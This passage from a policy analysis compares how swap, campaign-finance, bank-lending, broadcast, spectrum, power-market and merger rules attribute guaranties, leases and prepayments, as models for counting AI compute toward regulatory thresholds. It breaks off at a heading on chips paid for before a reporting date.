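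The strongest academic estimate, from *Unintended Consequences of the Global Derivatives Market Reform* (Gandré, Mariathasan and colleagues, 2024), is that American banks moved up to 60% of their privately negotiated derivatives business abroad after the American reforms took effect. The paper attributes the move to the costlier parts of the reforms. Removing a guaranty was one way to avoid those costs, but the 60% also includes business that banks moved in other ways.

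The banks were probably less concerned about registration than about other American rules that applied to a foreign affiliate's swaps only if they carried a guaranty, such as the requirement to trade the most common swaps on open electronic platforms. Bank executives told Levinson that European platforms were refusing to deal with them for fear of coming under the CFTC's authority, and that foreign clients were threatening to leave for other banks.

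### Did the risk leave with the guaranty?

The banks' lobbying group argued that removing guaranties reduced the risk to the American financial system, and that regulators should encourage it. This is at least partly right legally, because a parent that has guaranteed nothing can let its subsidiary fail, and the subsidiary's customers can't demand payment from the parent.

Better Markets (2014), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, replied that parents would rescue their foreign affiliates anyway, as some had in 2008. Swap prices give this argument some support. Investors told Levinson that the prices they paid hardly changed when the guaranties disappeared. Investors who expected American parents to abandon their London affiliates would presumably have demanded better terms.

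But some customers may have had little choice. JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign the new contract or find another bank. Other customers evidently valued the guaranty. They resisted, according to GlobalCapital's *London-based affiliates seek to maintain parent entity guarantees*, and some looked for a reading of the law that would let them keep the guaranty and still avoid the American trading rules.

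Greenberger also reports that American staff often arranged and executed swaps in the United States before the bank assigned the swaps to a London affiliate. CFTC staff tried to cover this practice in November 2013 by saying that American rules would generally apply to foreign dealers that regularly used staff in the United States. Twelve days later they gave registered foreign dealers relief from this position and went on to extend it several times, according to the CFTC's *Cross-Border Application of the Registration Thresholds and Certain Requirements* (2020).

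In October 2016 the CFTC proposed a rule that would also have covered "foreign consolidated subsidiaries", companies whose results appear in an American parent's accounts. A bank would gain nothing by deleting a guaranty, because the subsidiary's results would still appear in the parent's accounts. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in January 2020, citing changes in the market and in other countries' regulation.

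### Recourse and the significant risk subsidiary

The CFTC's 2020 rule narrowed the definition of a guaranty. An arrangement now counts only if one party to a swap has "rights of recourse" against the guarantor, meaning a legally enforceable right to collect from it at least some of what the other party owes. The right can be conditional, so an ordinary guaranty counts even before any default. A keepwell usually doesn't count, because only the subsidiary can enforce it.

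The definition also covers chains of guaranties. Suppose a Swiss affiliate guarantees a London company's swaps and can collect from its American parent if it has to pay. The rule treats the American parent as a guarantor too, so a group can't avoid the rule merely by putting a foreign company in the middle.

The CFTC added a size test for large subsidiaries without a guaranty. Sidley (2020) explains that the new category of "significant risk subsidiary" replaced both the foreign consolidated subsidiary and an older category for affiliates that pass their swap risks to an American company. The test applies to a foreign subsidiary whose ultimate American parent has more than $50 billion in consolidated assets. The subsidiary is significant if it accounts for at least 5% of the parent's equity capital, 10% of its revenue or 10% of its assets, each measured as a three-year average. All of its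 dealing then counts toward the $8 billion threshold, as an American company's would.

Take a parent with $400 billion in assets and $40 billion in equity, and a subsidiary with $30 billion in assets and $2.4 billion in equity. The subsidiary has only 7.5% of the assets but 6% of the equity, so it is significant. If the parent withdrew $600 million of the subsidiary's equity, leaving $1.8 billion, the averages would delay the effect:

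| Year after the withdrawal | Average equity over three years | Share of parent's equity | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2.2 billion | 5.5% | Yes |
| Second | $2.0 billion | 5.0% | Yes |
| Third | $1.8 billion | 4.5% | No |

Because the test uses averages, a company can't get below the limits with short-term manoeuvres, but it can still do so over a longer period. It could also divide the business between sister companies. The test counts a subsidiary's own subsidiaries but does not combine sister companies, so two sisters with 4% of the parent's equity each would both fall outside it if they also stayed below the revenue and asset limits.

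The test has two large exclusions. One covers foreign subsidiaries that the Federal Reserve already supervises as part of a bank holding company. The other covers subsidiaries whose home regulators apply international capital standards and comparable rules on collateral for swaps. The five banks that received the CFTC's letters in 2014 all belong to bank holding companies, so the size test generally doesn't reach their foreign subsidiaries. It therefore does little about the conduct that made a substitute for the guaranty necessary, though the CFTC could reasonably say that another regulator already monitors those subsidiaries' risks.

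In December 2025, CFTC staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against firms that also used the narrower 2020 definition of a guaranty for several requirements still under the broad 2013 definition, including electronic trading and the reporting of swap data. Sidley says a keepwell that gives the other party no claim on the parent therefore no longer brings a foreign company under these requirements. The staff position has no expiry date, but it binds only the three divisions that issued it, and the Commission could take a different view.

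Under the rule, a swap dealer may rely on a customer's written statement about whether it has an American guarantor, unless the dealer knows or should know that the statement is wrong. A similar provision would be useful for computing, where many guaranties are confidential, because a compute provider could ask each customer who has guaranteed its contracts without having to obtain the guaranties.

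### Campaign loans and advances

American campaign-finance law limits what each person may give, so it needs a rule for how much of a campaign loan counts as each guarantor's gift. In the 2025–26 election cycle, an individual could give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election, with the primary and the general election counted separately. Corporations can't give to federal candidates at all, so a corporation's guaranty of a campaign loan is unlawful whatever its size.

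The statute, 52 U.S.C. 30101, defines a contribution to include any "gift, subscription, loan, advance, or deposit of money" made to influence a federal election. If a supporter pays a campaign's $3,000 printing bill and expects the money back, the $3,000 counts immediately. A narrow exception covers travel and living expenses that the campaign repays, generally within 30 days, or within 60 days of the statement date if the supporter used a credit card. A compute rule built on this model would count a prepayment on the day of payment, even if the chips arrived two years later.

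A bank loan to a campaign is not a contribution by the bank if the bank lends on normal terms and has good assurance of repayment. The guarantors, however, count as lenders. Under the Federal Election Commission's regulation, 11 CFR 100.52, each guarantor contributes the portion of the loan for which he or she agreed in writing to be liable. If the agreement doesn't specify portions, each contributes an equal share of the unpaid balance.

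Suppose a campaign borrows $10,000 for a primary and two supporters guarantee the loan without specifying their shares. Each is treated as contributing $5,000, $1,500 over the limit. Repaying the loan the next month wouldn't cure the violation, because the regulation makes an excessive loan unlawful "whether or not it is repaid". If the agreement made one supporter liable for $3,500 and the other for $6,500, only the second would have exceeded the limit.

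If the loan is instead $7,000, again with equal shares, both supporters are exactly at the limit and can give nothing more for that election. Only the unpaid balance counts toward their limits. If the campaign repays $3,000, the balance falls to $4,000 and each share to $2,000, so each supporter could then give another $1,500.

Dividing the loan ensures that the guarantors' shares add up to the amount borrowed. If a $10,000 loan had two guarantors and counted in full against each, it would produce $20,000 of contributions. But lenders often prefer that each guarantor promise to pay the whole loan if the other doesn't. Read literally, the regulation could then attribute $10,000 to each, because each agreed in writing to be liable for that amount. The statute, however, divides the unpaid balance by the number of guarantors, which suggests equal shares.

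### Loans to different borrowers

Bank lending limits are meant to keep one borrower's failure from causing a bank to fail. Under 12 CFR part 32, the regulation for national banks and savings associations, a bank may generally lend up to 15% of its capital and surplus to one borrower. It may lend another 10% against collateral that it could sell quickly at a quoted price. The collateral must be financial instruments or bullion, so AI chips don't qualify.

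Without further rules, a borrower could get around the limit by setting up several companies. The regulation therefore combines loans to different borrowers in two situations. Under the direct-benefit test, a loan to one person also counts as a loan to anyone else who receives the money or assets bought with it, up to the amount they received. The test doesn't apply if they received the money or assets through a genuine sale on ordinary commercial terms.

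Suppose a bank has $1 billion of capital and surplus, and thus a basic limit of $150 million, and has lent company B $100 million. It then lends $120 million to company A, which passes $60 million to B. Under the test, the bank's loans to B now total $160 million, which is over the limit. If A had instead used the $60 million to buy servers from B at a fair price, B's total would have stayed at $100 million.

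Under the common-enterprise test, the bank adds loans together in any of four cases:

- the borrowers rely on the same source of repayment, and neither has other income that could fully repay its loan and its other debts;
- the borrowers are under common control, and one gets at least half of its annual receipts from the other or makes at least half of its payments to it;
- the borrowers are using the loans to acquire a business in which they will together own more than half of the votes;
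- the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises these banks, finds a common enterprise on the facts.

The first case resembles a common way of financing data centres. Suppose a bank lends $100 million to each of two special-purpose companies with different owners. Each company owns one building and leases it to the same AI developer. If neither has any other income, the bank would probably have to combine the loans, because the developer's rent is meant to repay both. The total would be $200 million, well over the limit, even though neither company controls the other.

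A bank need not combine loans to a parent and its subsidiaries unless one of the two tests applies, but it may not lend the whole corporate group more than 50% of its own capital and surplus. In the example, the group could borrow up to $500 million from the bank through companies that were financially independent of each other.

The regulation treats a guaranty differently depending on who gives it. If the bank guarantees a customer's debt to someone else, the guaranty counts as a loan to that customer. A bank that had lent a developer $100 million and guaranteed $60 million of the developer's rent would have $160 million of exposure, again over the limit, even if it never expected to pay any of the rent.

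If an outsider guarantees a loan that the bank has made, the bank adds the loan to the guarantor's total only if the direct-benefit or common-enterprise test is met. This fits the limit's purpose, because an outsider's promise gives the bank another person to collect from, whereas the bank's own promise exposes it to a loss.

### Count in full, divide or combine

To see how the methods differ for computing, imagine a capacity threshold of 1,000 chips. Two special-purpose companies own 600 chips each and lease all of them to one developer, whose rent is their only income. Two unrelated companies, X and Y, each guarantee half of the rent on all the chips. The table shows what each method would add to the parties' totals, leaving aside the 1,200 chips that the developer itself can use:

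| Method | X | Y | Special-purpose companies | Who exceeds 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count in full | 1,200 | 1,200 | 600 each | X and Y |
| Divide | 600 | 600 | 600 each | Nobody |
| Combine | 0 | 0 | 1,200 together | The two special-purpose companies |

Full counting encourages backers to offer support in a form that the definition omits. X could withdraw its guaranty to the landlords and instead promise the developer enough money to stay solvent. The developer would have much the same backing, but the promise would not be a guaranty under the 2020 swaps definition because the landlords would have no claim on X. The regulator can respond by defining a guaranty broadly, as the CFTC did in 2013, or by adding a test that doesn't depend on a guaranty, such as the size of a subsidiary. The drawback of a broad definition is that a backer covering 1% of the rent would have as many chips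 counted toward its total as one covering all of it.

Dividing a loan among its guarantors encourages the borrower to find more of them. The campaign with the $10,000 loan could bring both supporters within the limit by adding a third, because each share would fall to about $3,333. The formula would count the third guarantor even if that person had no money. Campaign law addresses this by prohibiting contributions in another person's name and requiring campaigns to disclose who guaranteed their loans. A compute regulator could also treat guarantors under common control as one, and ignore those that plainly couldn't pay.

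Rules that combine related companies' totals give those companies a reason to look independent. A special-purpose company could rent part of its building to a second tenant so that the developer was not its only source of income. Affiliates could keep their dealings with each other at 49% of receipts and payments, just below the cutoff. Under the bank rule, the special-purpose company's other income matters only if it could repay the whole loan. The OCC can also counter either tactic by combining loans that fall outside the numerical tests. This discretion creates uncertainty, because a bank may not know that two loans belong together until the OCC says so.

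A more basic difficulty in borrowing from these fields is that a guaranty alone doesn't change who can use chips, which is what a capacity threshold addresses. Swap registration, campaign limits and lending limits all address who might lose or provide money, and a guaranty directly affects that.

The direct-benefit test is easier to adapt because it depends on who gets to use the asset. If the developer let an affiliate use 400 of its 1,200 chips, a similar rule for compute would add 400 chips to the affiliate's total and leave the developer's unchanged, whoever had guaranteed the rent. The compute rule would need a different exception for commercial deals, however. The bank rule disregards money paid in a genuine sale, but a customer that rents 400 chips at the market price can train as large a model as an affiliate that gets them free.

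## Leased airtime, radio spectrum and power-plant capacity

Two American regulators have had to decide how to count resources that one company owns and another uses. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) counts some leased airtime and radio spectrum toward both companies' totals. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) generally assigns a power plant's capacity to whoever controls it, so the owner's total can fall when another company controls the plant.

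### The 15% limit on airtime

The FCC limits how many stations one company may hold in a local market. The limit is two for television, and for radio it ranges from five in the smallest markets to eight in the largest. A company at its limit could still take over much of a competitor's schedule through "time brokerage", in which a station sells blocks of airtime to a broker that supplies the programmes and sells their advertising. The FCC (1992) restricted local radio brokerage in the same order that relaxed its ownership limits.

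Under the current rule, section 73.3555 in eCFR's *Radio Broadcast Services* (2026), the FCC treats a company with an interest in one station as having an interest in a second station in the same market if it brokers more than 15% of the second station's weekly broadcast time. For a station that broadcasts around the clock, 15% is 25.2 hours a week. A television company with two stations could therefore program 25 hours a week on a third in the same market and stay within the limit, but at 26 hours the FCC would count it as having three. A broker with no station in that market could program all 168 hours without triggering this test.

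Leasing a 26th hour of airtime adds a whole station to the company's total. That suits a limit on the number of stations, but it would work badly for a limit on computing power. A tenant leasing 16% of a data centre with 100,000 chips would have all 100,000 added to its total, though it could use only 16,000.

The rule adds together the hours bought by companies under common control, regardless of who made the programmes. The contract must also include the station owner's certification that it keeps ultimate control over the station's finances, staff and programming. The FCC still counts the station toward the broker's total as well as the owner's.

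### Lenders and holders of options

The FCC is more lenient toward financial backers. Warrants and options normally don't count until the holder converts them into voting shares, so a compute rule on this model would probably disregard Google's unexercised warrants in TeraWulf. A loan doesn't count by itself either. A backer's interest counts if its debt and equity together exceed 33% of the station's total value and the backer either supplies more than 15% of the station's programming or has an attributable interest in another station in the same market.

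Suppose a station has $100 million of debt and equity, including a $35 million loan. The station counts toward the lender's total if the lender owns a competing station in the same city, but not if the lender is an insurance company with no other connection to broadcasting. If the competitor instead guaranteed a $35 million loan from a bank, the test would apparently not apply, because the competitor would hold neither debt nor equity in the station. A compute regulator that copied this test would have to mention guaranties expressly to include them.

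### The dispute over advertising sales

In a joint sales agreement, one station (the broker) sells another's advertising time but doesn't supply its programmes. The FCC began counting these agreements for radio in 2003. It explained the following year that the broker normally bears much of the market risk and can set prices and hire the sales staff. Many television stations made similar agreements, and some also produced local news together. The Congressional Research Service (2013) noted that the television rules counted time brokerage but none of these other arrangements.

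The FCC's *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2014) also counted television agreements toward its ownership limits if they covered more than 15% of a station's weekly advertising time. The FCC reasoned that a company controlling a station's main source of revenue could influence how the station was run. Companies pushed over the limit by this change could end the agreement or cut it to 15%, according to an FCC compliance guide (2016).

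Over the next seven years, the courts and the FCC repeatedly removed and restored the rule. In May 2016 a federal appeals court struck it down because the FCC had extended the reach of its ownership limits without first completing a required review of whether they were still justified. The FCC finished that review and readopted the rule in its *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2016). In November 2017 the agency, under a new majority, repealed the rule in an order published as *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2018). The same appeals court overturned the repeal in 2019, mainly because the FCC had not properly studied the effect on station ownership by women and minorities, and the FCC (2020) reinstated the rule. In 2021 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision, which removed the rule again.

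None of these rulings settled whether selling a station's advertising gives a company influence over the station. The July 2026 regulations count advertising sales agreements for radio only. A television company can sell all of a competitor's advertising without adding a station to its total, as long as it programs no more than 15% of the competitor's hours.

The FCC is now loosening the limits. Television stations that a company brokered also counted toward a national cap, which barred a company from holding stations that together reached more than 39% of television households. The FCC (2026) has repealed that cap, effective 11 January 2027. In November 2026 it also released a draft order that would turn the local limits into "baselines", which a company could exceed by showing that a deal served the public interest. The Legal 500's *FCC To Consider Ending Bright-Line Local Ownership Restrictions*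 (2026) reports that the vote is due on 17 December. Attribution would still matter under the draft, because the FCC would have to count a company's stations to tell whether a deal exceeded the baseline.

The FCC would find it hard to count television sales agreements again. In July 2025 another appeals court read the law on ownership reviews as a mandate to deregulate. The agency's chief of staff has since said that the FCC can modify or remove ownership rules "but we can't tighten them", according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Comments in Latest Broadcast Ownership Review* (2026). Counting more agreements toward a limit would probably amount to tightening it.

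### Does counting deter useful sharing?

Broadcasters say that sharing staff and sales pays for local news that a small station couldn't afford alone, and that companies will share less if sharing counts toward their ownership limit. Their most specific recent evidence, however, is about common ownership. The broadcaster Scripps says that after it bought a second station in Salt Lake City in 2021, it added 25 hours a week of local news to a station that had had none, according to NewscastStudio's *Major broadcasters push FCC to scrap local TV ownership limits* (2026). Scripps chose the example, and it doesn't show whether a sales agreement would have had the same effect.

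TV Technology's *FCC Outlines 'More Flexible Approach' in Approving Broadcast Ownership Transactions* reports that cable associations and a coalition including the advocacy group Public Knowledge linked past mergers to newsroom closures and fewer local reporters. The satellite company DirecTV argues that a combined broadcaster can demand higher fees from companies that carry its channels. These arguments against mergers apply to sales agreements only to the extent that they make two stations behave like one.

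The FCC rejected the objection in 2014, when it found that the benefits of counting television sales agreements outweighed the costs. It accepted the objection in 2017, when it decided that the evidence didn't show enough influence to justify counting the agreements and that they had helped stations serve the public. The agreements had not changed much in those three years, so the reversal mostly reflects how different commissioners weighed limited evidence.

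The 15% allowance partly addresses the objection because it exempts smaller arrangements. Counting an agreement also doesn't prohibit it. Under the 2014 rule, a television company could still sell all of a second station's advertising wherever the FCC would have let it own both stations. The rule deterred sharing by companies already at the ownership limit, which in many markets was then a single station. Those companies were also the most likely to use sharing to get around the limit.

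### Spectrum counted twice

Mobile operators need licences to use radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carries their signals. When an operator wants to acquire more, the FCC first applies a screen set at roughly a third of the spectrum suitable for mobile service in the area. If the deal would take the operator above the screen, the FCC reviews it more closely but may still approve it.

Licence holders can also lease out their spectrum, and the FCC's *Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers to the Development* describes two kinds of lease. In a "spectrum manager" lease, the licence holder keeps control over how the tenant uses the frequencies. In a "de facto transfer" lease, it keeps the licence but passes control of the spectrum to the tenant for a set period.

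The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules governing mobile spectrum holdings* (section 20.22) requires applicants for long-term transfer leases, and for certain long-term manager leases, to show that the lease serves the public interest. A lease is long-term if it lasts more than a year, either in a single term or in a series of shorter ones. When these leases are for commercial service, the FCC counts the spectrum toward the totals of the licence holder, the tenant and any subtenant. It uses these totals for the screen and for any limit on what an operator may buy at auction.

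Suppose an area has 600 megahertz of suitable spectrum, so the screen is about 200. Operator A has licences for 180 and operator B for 190. B leases 40 to A for five years. A's total rises to 220, so the lease gets a closer review. B's total stays at 190, although it can use only 150 during the lease. Buying another 20 would then bring B's total to 210, so that purchase would get a closer review too.

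Counting the 40 megahertz toward B's total is reasonable because B will get it back. But B gains no room under the screen by leasing out spectrum it doesn't need, so the objection about deterrence is stronger here. The consequence is mild because the FCC can consider the lease during its review and still approve the purchase. Under a fixed cap, B would have to give up the purchase or sell the leased spectrum outright.

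Under the Code of Federal Regulations, spectrum can count toward someone other than the licence holder through a lease, a non-controlling interest of 10% or more, or "any means of actual working control". The leasing test is simpler to apply because the FCC can add the spectrum to both parties' totals without deciding which one is in control.

### Power plants and the company that controls them

FERC lets a company sell wholesale electricity at market prices only if the company shows that it lacks market power or has adequately limited it. Market power is the ability to raise prices by holding back supply. In one of two initial tests, FERC presumes that a company with 20% or more of the uncommitted generating capacity in a market has market power, though the company can submit evidence that it doesn't. The other test is whether the market could meet peak demand without that company.

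FERC's *Market-Based Rates for Wholesale Sales of Electric Energy, Capacity and Ancillary Services* (2007), known as Order 697, set out how to conduct these tests. Brattle's *Changes to the FERC's Market-Based Rates Requirements* (2007) explains that a supplier must include both the resources it owns and those it controls. If a contract gives another company operational control of a plant, FERC assigns the capacity to that company instead of the owner. Control depends mainly on who can affect whether the plant's power reaches the market.

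Under a "tolling agreement", the customer supplies the fuel, decides when the plant runs and takes the electricity, while the owner receives a fee for keeping the plant available. The customer could push up prices by leaving the plant idle, so the plant's capacity should count toward the customer's total. An engineering firm that runs a plant on the owner's instructions can't decide to leave it idle, so the capacity shouldn't count toward the firm's total.

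FERC looks at the whole contract to decide who controls the capacity, and declined to list powers that always amount to control. This makes the test harder to avoid by rewording a clause, but leaves companies less certain of the result. To reduce disputes, FERC asks a seller to state who controls the capacity and to seek a letter from the other party agreeing. FERC's *Market-Based Rates for Wholesale Sales of Electric Energy, Capacity and Ancillary Services* (2008) confirmed the basic approach.

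Contract length also matters. According to Brattle, independent producers can deduct power they have committed to retail customers for a year or more. In Order 816 (2015), FERC also allowed sellers to explain that their capacity is fully committed under long-term contracts instead of carrying out the initial tests. To qualify, none of the capacity can be available to them or their affiliates for at least a year.

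Order 816 also addressed a gap in the control test. An owner could deduct a long-term sale from its total, while the buyer left the same capacity out of its own total because it didn't operate the plant. FERC therefore told buyers to count long-term firm purchases that came with firm transmission rights, even if the buyer had no operational control.

FERC's approach creates different incentives from the FCC's. Attribution encourages an owner close to 20% to sell power under a long contract, because the sale can lower its total, but gives a buyer close to 20% a reason to avoid the deal.

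### An owner that leases out 60%

Suppose a market has 4,000 megawatts of capacity. One company owns 1,000 and leases 600 of those, or 60%, to a second company that has 300 of its own. Other companies own the remaining 2,700. The table leaves out reserves and other commitments, and shows each company's share of the 4,000 in brackets.

| Method | Owner | Tenant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count by ownership | 1,000 MW (25%) | 300 MW (7.5%) | 1,300 MW |
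| Count once, by control | 400 MW (10%) | 900 MW (22.5%) | 1,300 MW |
| Count for both | 1,000 MW (25%) | 900 MW (22.5%) | 1,900 MW |
| Owner deducts, tenant doesn't add | 400 MW (10%) | 300 MW (7.5%) | 700 MW |

If the limit is 20%, the owner exceeds it in the first row, the tenant in the second, and both in the third. Neither exceeds it in the last row, because 600 megawatts of existing capacity are left out of the count. Order 816 addressed this gap.

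Double counting can also distort the market total. A regulator that added up the companies' figures in the third row would get 4,600 megawatts instead of 4,000. The tenant would then pass, because its 900 megawatts would be 19.6% of the market. A compute threshold set as a fixed number of chips avoids this problem, but a government using the same reports to estimate national capacity would still have to identify the shared chips and subtract them once.

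Double counting does more harm under a cap than under a reporting duty. If the megawatts were chips and the cap were 800, the owner would exceed it with 1,000 chips, even though it can currently use only 400 of them. Leasing out more chips wouldn't bring the owner under the cap, so it would have to sell at least 200.

### Choices for a compute rule

The rules differ in when a contract starts to count, what shows control, and whether the owner's total falls:

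| Contract | When it counts | What shows control | Does the owner's total fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airtime | More than 15% of weekly hours, if the broker has another station in the market | The share is enough | No |
| Radio advertising sales | More than 15% of weekly advertising time, with the same condition | The share is enough | No |
| Mobile spectrum | More than a year, for commercial service | A covered lease is enough | No |
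| Generating capacity | Generally a year or more | Power over whether output reaches the market; since 2015, a long-term firm purchase can be enough | Yes, for capacity committed to others |

FERC's control test would suit many cloud contracts. Although the cloud company keeps the machines, a developer that reserves 30,000 chips and decides what they run is in much the same position as the customer in a tolling agreement, so the chips would move to the developer's total. If the cloud company could give the chips to other customers whenever it liked, they would stay in its total. The test also avoids the lease-accounting question of whether the customer uses an identifiable asset.

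Whether leased-out chips should still count toward the owner's total depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. If the concern is what a company can train now, chips it has leased out for three years shouldn't count. But a regulator concerned with how much computing a few companies could eventually control has a reason to keep counting them, as the FCC does with leased spectrum, since the owner gets the chips back when the lease ends.

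The one-year minimum is least suited to computing. A year is short for a power contract or a mobile network, but the training run in the earlier example passed 10^26 operations in less than 100 days. A developer could lease 30,000 chips for four months, train the model and return the chips without the lease counting toward its capacity. Adding successive leases together, as the spectrum rules do, would catch a developer that kept renewing, but not one that needed the chips only once.

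## Prepayment before control: Canon's purchase of Toshiba Medical Systems

Merger regulators have had to decide whether a company that has paid for a business but doesn't yet control it has already begun to take it over. In March 2016 Canon, the Japanese maker of cameras and copiers, paid about €5.28 billion for Toshiba Medical Systems, which makes medical scanners. Canon took control nine months later. Authorities in Europe and the United States penalised Canon for going ahead before they had reviewed the deal. A developer could do something similar by paying for chips before a reporting date and starting to use them after it.

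### Notice first, control later

Companies planning a large merger must usually notify the competition authorities and wait for clearance before completing it, because a merger is hard to undo. The EU's Merger Regulation requires both, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaching either duty. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires the buyer and the seller to file and then normally wait 30 days.

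Toshiba didn't have time to wait. After an accounting scandal, it risked reporting that its debts exceeded its assets when its financial year ended on 31 March 2016. The European Commission's *Case M.8179* (2019), the decision that fined Canon, describes how Toshiba first proposed that the winning bidder buy just under 20% of the medical business and prepay for the rest. Toshiba would have kept control until the authorities approved the sale. If they hadn't done so by June, it would have refunded the prepayment minus ¥35 billion, about €290 million. (The decision converts this to €29.1 million, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.)

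Canon offered something better for Toshiba, the full price with no refund. The deal had four steps:

1. On 8 March, lawyers set up a company called MS Holding. Its three shareholders were a lawyer, an accountant and a business executive.
2. Toshiba Medical replaced its ordinary shares with 20 voting shares, one non-voting share and 100 options to obtain 134,980,000 new voting shares.
3. On 17 March, MS Holding bought the 20 voting shares for ¥98,600 (about €800), which gave it all the votes. Canon bought the non-voting share for ¥4,930 (€40) and the options for ¥665.5 billion (€5.28 billion).
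4. On 19 December, after China became the last authority to approve the deal, Canon used its options. Toshiba Medical then bought back MS Holding's shares for ¥36.1 million (€300,000), a sum fixed in advance.

Both buyers paid about ¥4,930 for each share or potential share, and Canon supplied more than 99.9999% of the money. MS Holding had every vote only because the shares covered by Canon's options had not yet been issued. Canon's one non-voting share carried a veto that stopped MS Holding from forcing Canon to sell those options.

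### Why the steps counted as one purchase

The European Commission decided in June 2019 that the March and December steps were a single acquisition. The EU courts treat steps as one acquisition if the parties would not have agreed to one without the other. MS Holding could not have bought control of a €5.28 billion company for €800 without Canon's payment, and Canon would not have paid the full price for options it didn't expect to use.

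Canon argued that the steps were separable because nothing in the March purchase automatically gave it control. It also said that MS Holding was independent and that the structure served Toshiba's needs, not Canon's. But Canon's letter to Toshiba had proposed a company "for the sole purpose of holding" the voting shares, and the two companies had agreed that MS Holding would generally not exercise its rights as a shareholder. Canon pointed to six shareholder meetings held while MS Holding had the votes, two of which declared dividends. This was weak evidence of independence. Those two meetings took place in the last month before Canon took over, and Toshiba Medical said it had attended no meetings with MS Holding in the first six months.

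Canon's better argument was that anyone who buys an option on a company bears some risk that the company will lose value, and the Commission does not normally treat that as a takeover. The Commission replied that the buyer of an ordinary option pays only a premium. Suppose an option to buy a €5 billion company costs €200 million. If the company's value falls by €1 billion, the holder can let the option lapse and lose only the €200 million. Canon had already paid the full price, so it would have borne the whole loss. It could not get its money back if an authority blocked the deal, although it could sell the options to a buyer of its choice.

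The Commission accepted that none of this gave Canon control in March. It found a breach because EU law also prohibits steps that contribute to a change of control, a test the EU's Court of Justice set out in a 2018 case. KPMG's Danish firm had ended its agreement with the international KPMG network before the authorities cleared its merger with Ernst & Young. The court found no early implementation, partly because the withdrawal gave Ernst & Young no influence over the Danish firm. Canon's purchase, by contrast, gave it the power to decide who would eventually own Toshiba Medical.

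Canon also said the March step was unnecessary, because it could have bought the shares on condition that the authorities approved, or bought an ordinary option. The Commission considered only the structure the companies had chosen. Within that structure, MS Holding's purchase was what let Toshiba give up the business and keep the money before 31 March.

### The fine and the court's judgment

The Commission fined Canon €14 million for failing to notify in time and another €14 million for failing to wait for clearance. The total was about 0.5% of the purchase price and less than 0.1% of Canon's 2018 turnover. A bidder might accept fines of that size to win a €5.28 billion auction.

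The Commission took into account that the merger raised no competition concerns. Canon had argued that it therefore had no reason to avoid a review, and that the law was unclear. The Commission answered that its 2007 guidance already covered "warehousing", in which an interim owner holds a business for the eventual buyer. Canon could also have asked for permission to proceed early, but didn't.

Canon challenged the decision in case T-609/19 and lost on every point in May 2022. *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Canon* (General Court of the European Union, 2022) explains that the question was whether the March steps contributed "in whole or in part" to the change of control, not whether Canon already had control. The court also rejected Canon's argument that a partial takeover requires partial control. A company either has control or does not, but it can carry out part of a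 takeover before it has control. Canon could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law within two months and ten days. Jourdan, Czapracka and colleagues (2022) conclude in *EU General Court confirms EC decision fining Canon €28 million* that EU law does not allow such structures without the Commission's express permission.

### The American settlement

The American government went further and alleged that Canon already owned the business in March. Its complaint (*United States v. Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation*, Federal Register, 2019) relied on "beneficial ownership", which depends on who gains or loses when the shares change in value, who controls the votes and who can decide to sell. MS Holding had the votes, but its fixed payment left the gains and losses with Canon.

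The complaint also argued that a truly independent owner, knowing that it would soon have to sell the company at a fixed price, would first have taken as much money as possible out of it. MS Holding sold none of the company's assets and took only a small fraction of its profits as dividends.

The government asked for at least $6.36 million from each company, or $40,000 for each of 159 days. Canon and Toshiba settled for $2.5 million each and agreed to set up compliance programmes, according to *Canon Inc., Toshiba Corporation Agree to Pay $5 Million* (2019) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the HSR Act with the Justice Department. Neither company admitted a violation, and because they settled, no American court decided whether Canon had become the owner in March.

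### A general rule against avoidance

The American case relied on section 801.90 of the HSR rules, a general anti-avoidance clause. Under this section, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), the authorities disregard any device used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

An aggregation rule instead specifies whose holdings to add together, whatever the parties intended, which makes it more predictable but easier to plan around. The law firm HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) gives an example from 1987, when buyers had to file once they held more than $15 million of a company's shares. The British construction group Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American chemical and construction company. It then formed a partnership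 with two financial institutions, and the partnership bought more. No partner held half of the partnership, so the rules did not add the partnership's shares to Beazer's. Beazer later bought out the institutions on terms agreed in advance. The government called the partnership an avoidance device, and Beazer paid $760,000 to settle.

A buyer doesn't break the rule merely by wanting to avoid a filing. The FTC says a buyer may deliberately stay below the threshold if it has really bought no more than that. HSF Kramer says a buyer may also split a purchase into two closings, as long as it pays for the part above the threshold only after clearance.

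After the Canon case, FTC staff proposed asking only whether the benefit that motivated the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. A tax saving unrelated to the filing would be acceptable. Toshiba also had a legitimate motive, to repair its accounts, but it could get the money by 31 March only by not waiting for clearance. HSF Kramer thinks one question is too simple, and would also consider whether the buyer paid in full before filing, whether it took on the risk, and whether ownership moved again after clearance.

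Companies can find it hard to predict what such a broad rule covers. FTC staff advised in 2003 that special dividends could never be avoidance devices, but the FTC has since withdrawn that advice. In November 2025 the agency objected to the structure of the drug company Novo Nordisk's bid for Metsera. Novo Nordisk would have paid $6 billion in cash before the HSR filing. Pfizer bought Metsera instead, so the objection was never tested.

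The rule might not cover Nvidia's deal with Groq, a chip designer. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, and hired many of its key employees. Neither company filed, and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that the deal might have been structured to avoid filing. HSF Kramer disagrees, because Groq stayed in business and could license its technology to others, and nobody was holding anything on Nvidia's behalf. Those facts distinguish the deal from Canon's, but they don't answer the senators' concern that a licence is worth less to others without Groq's engineers.

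### Chips paid for before a reporting date

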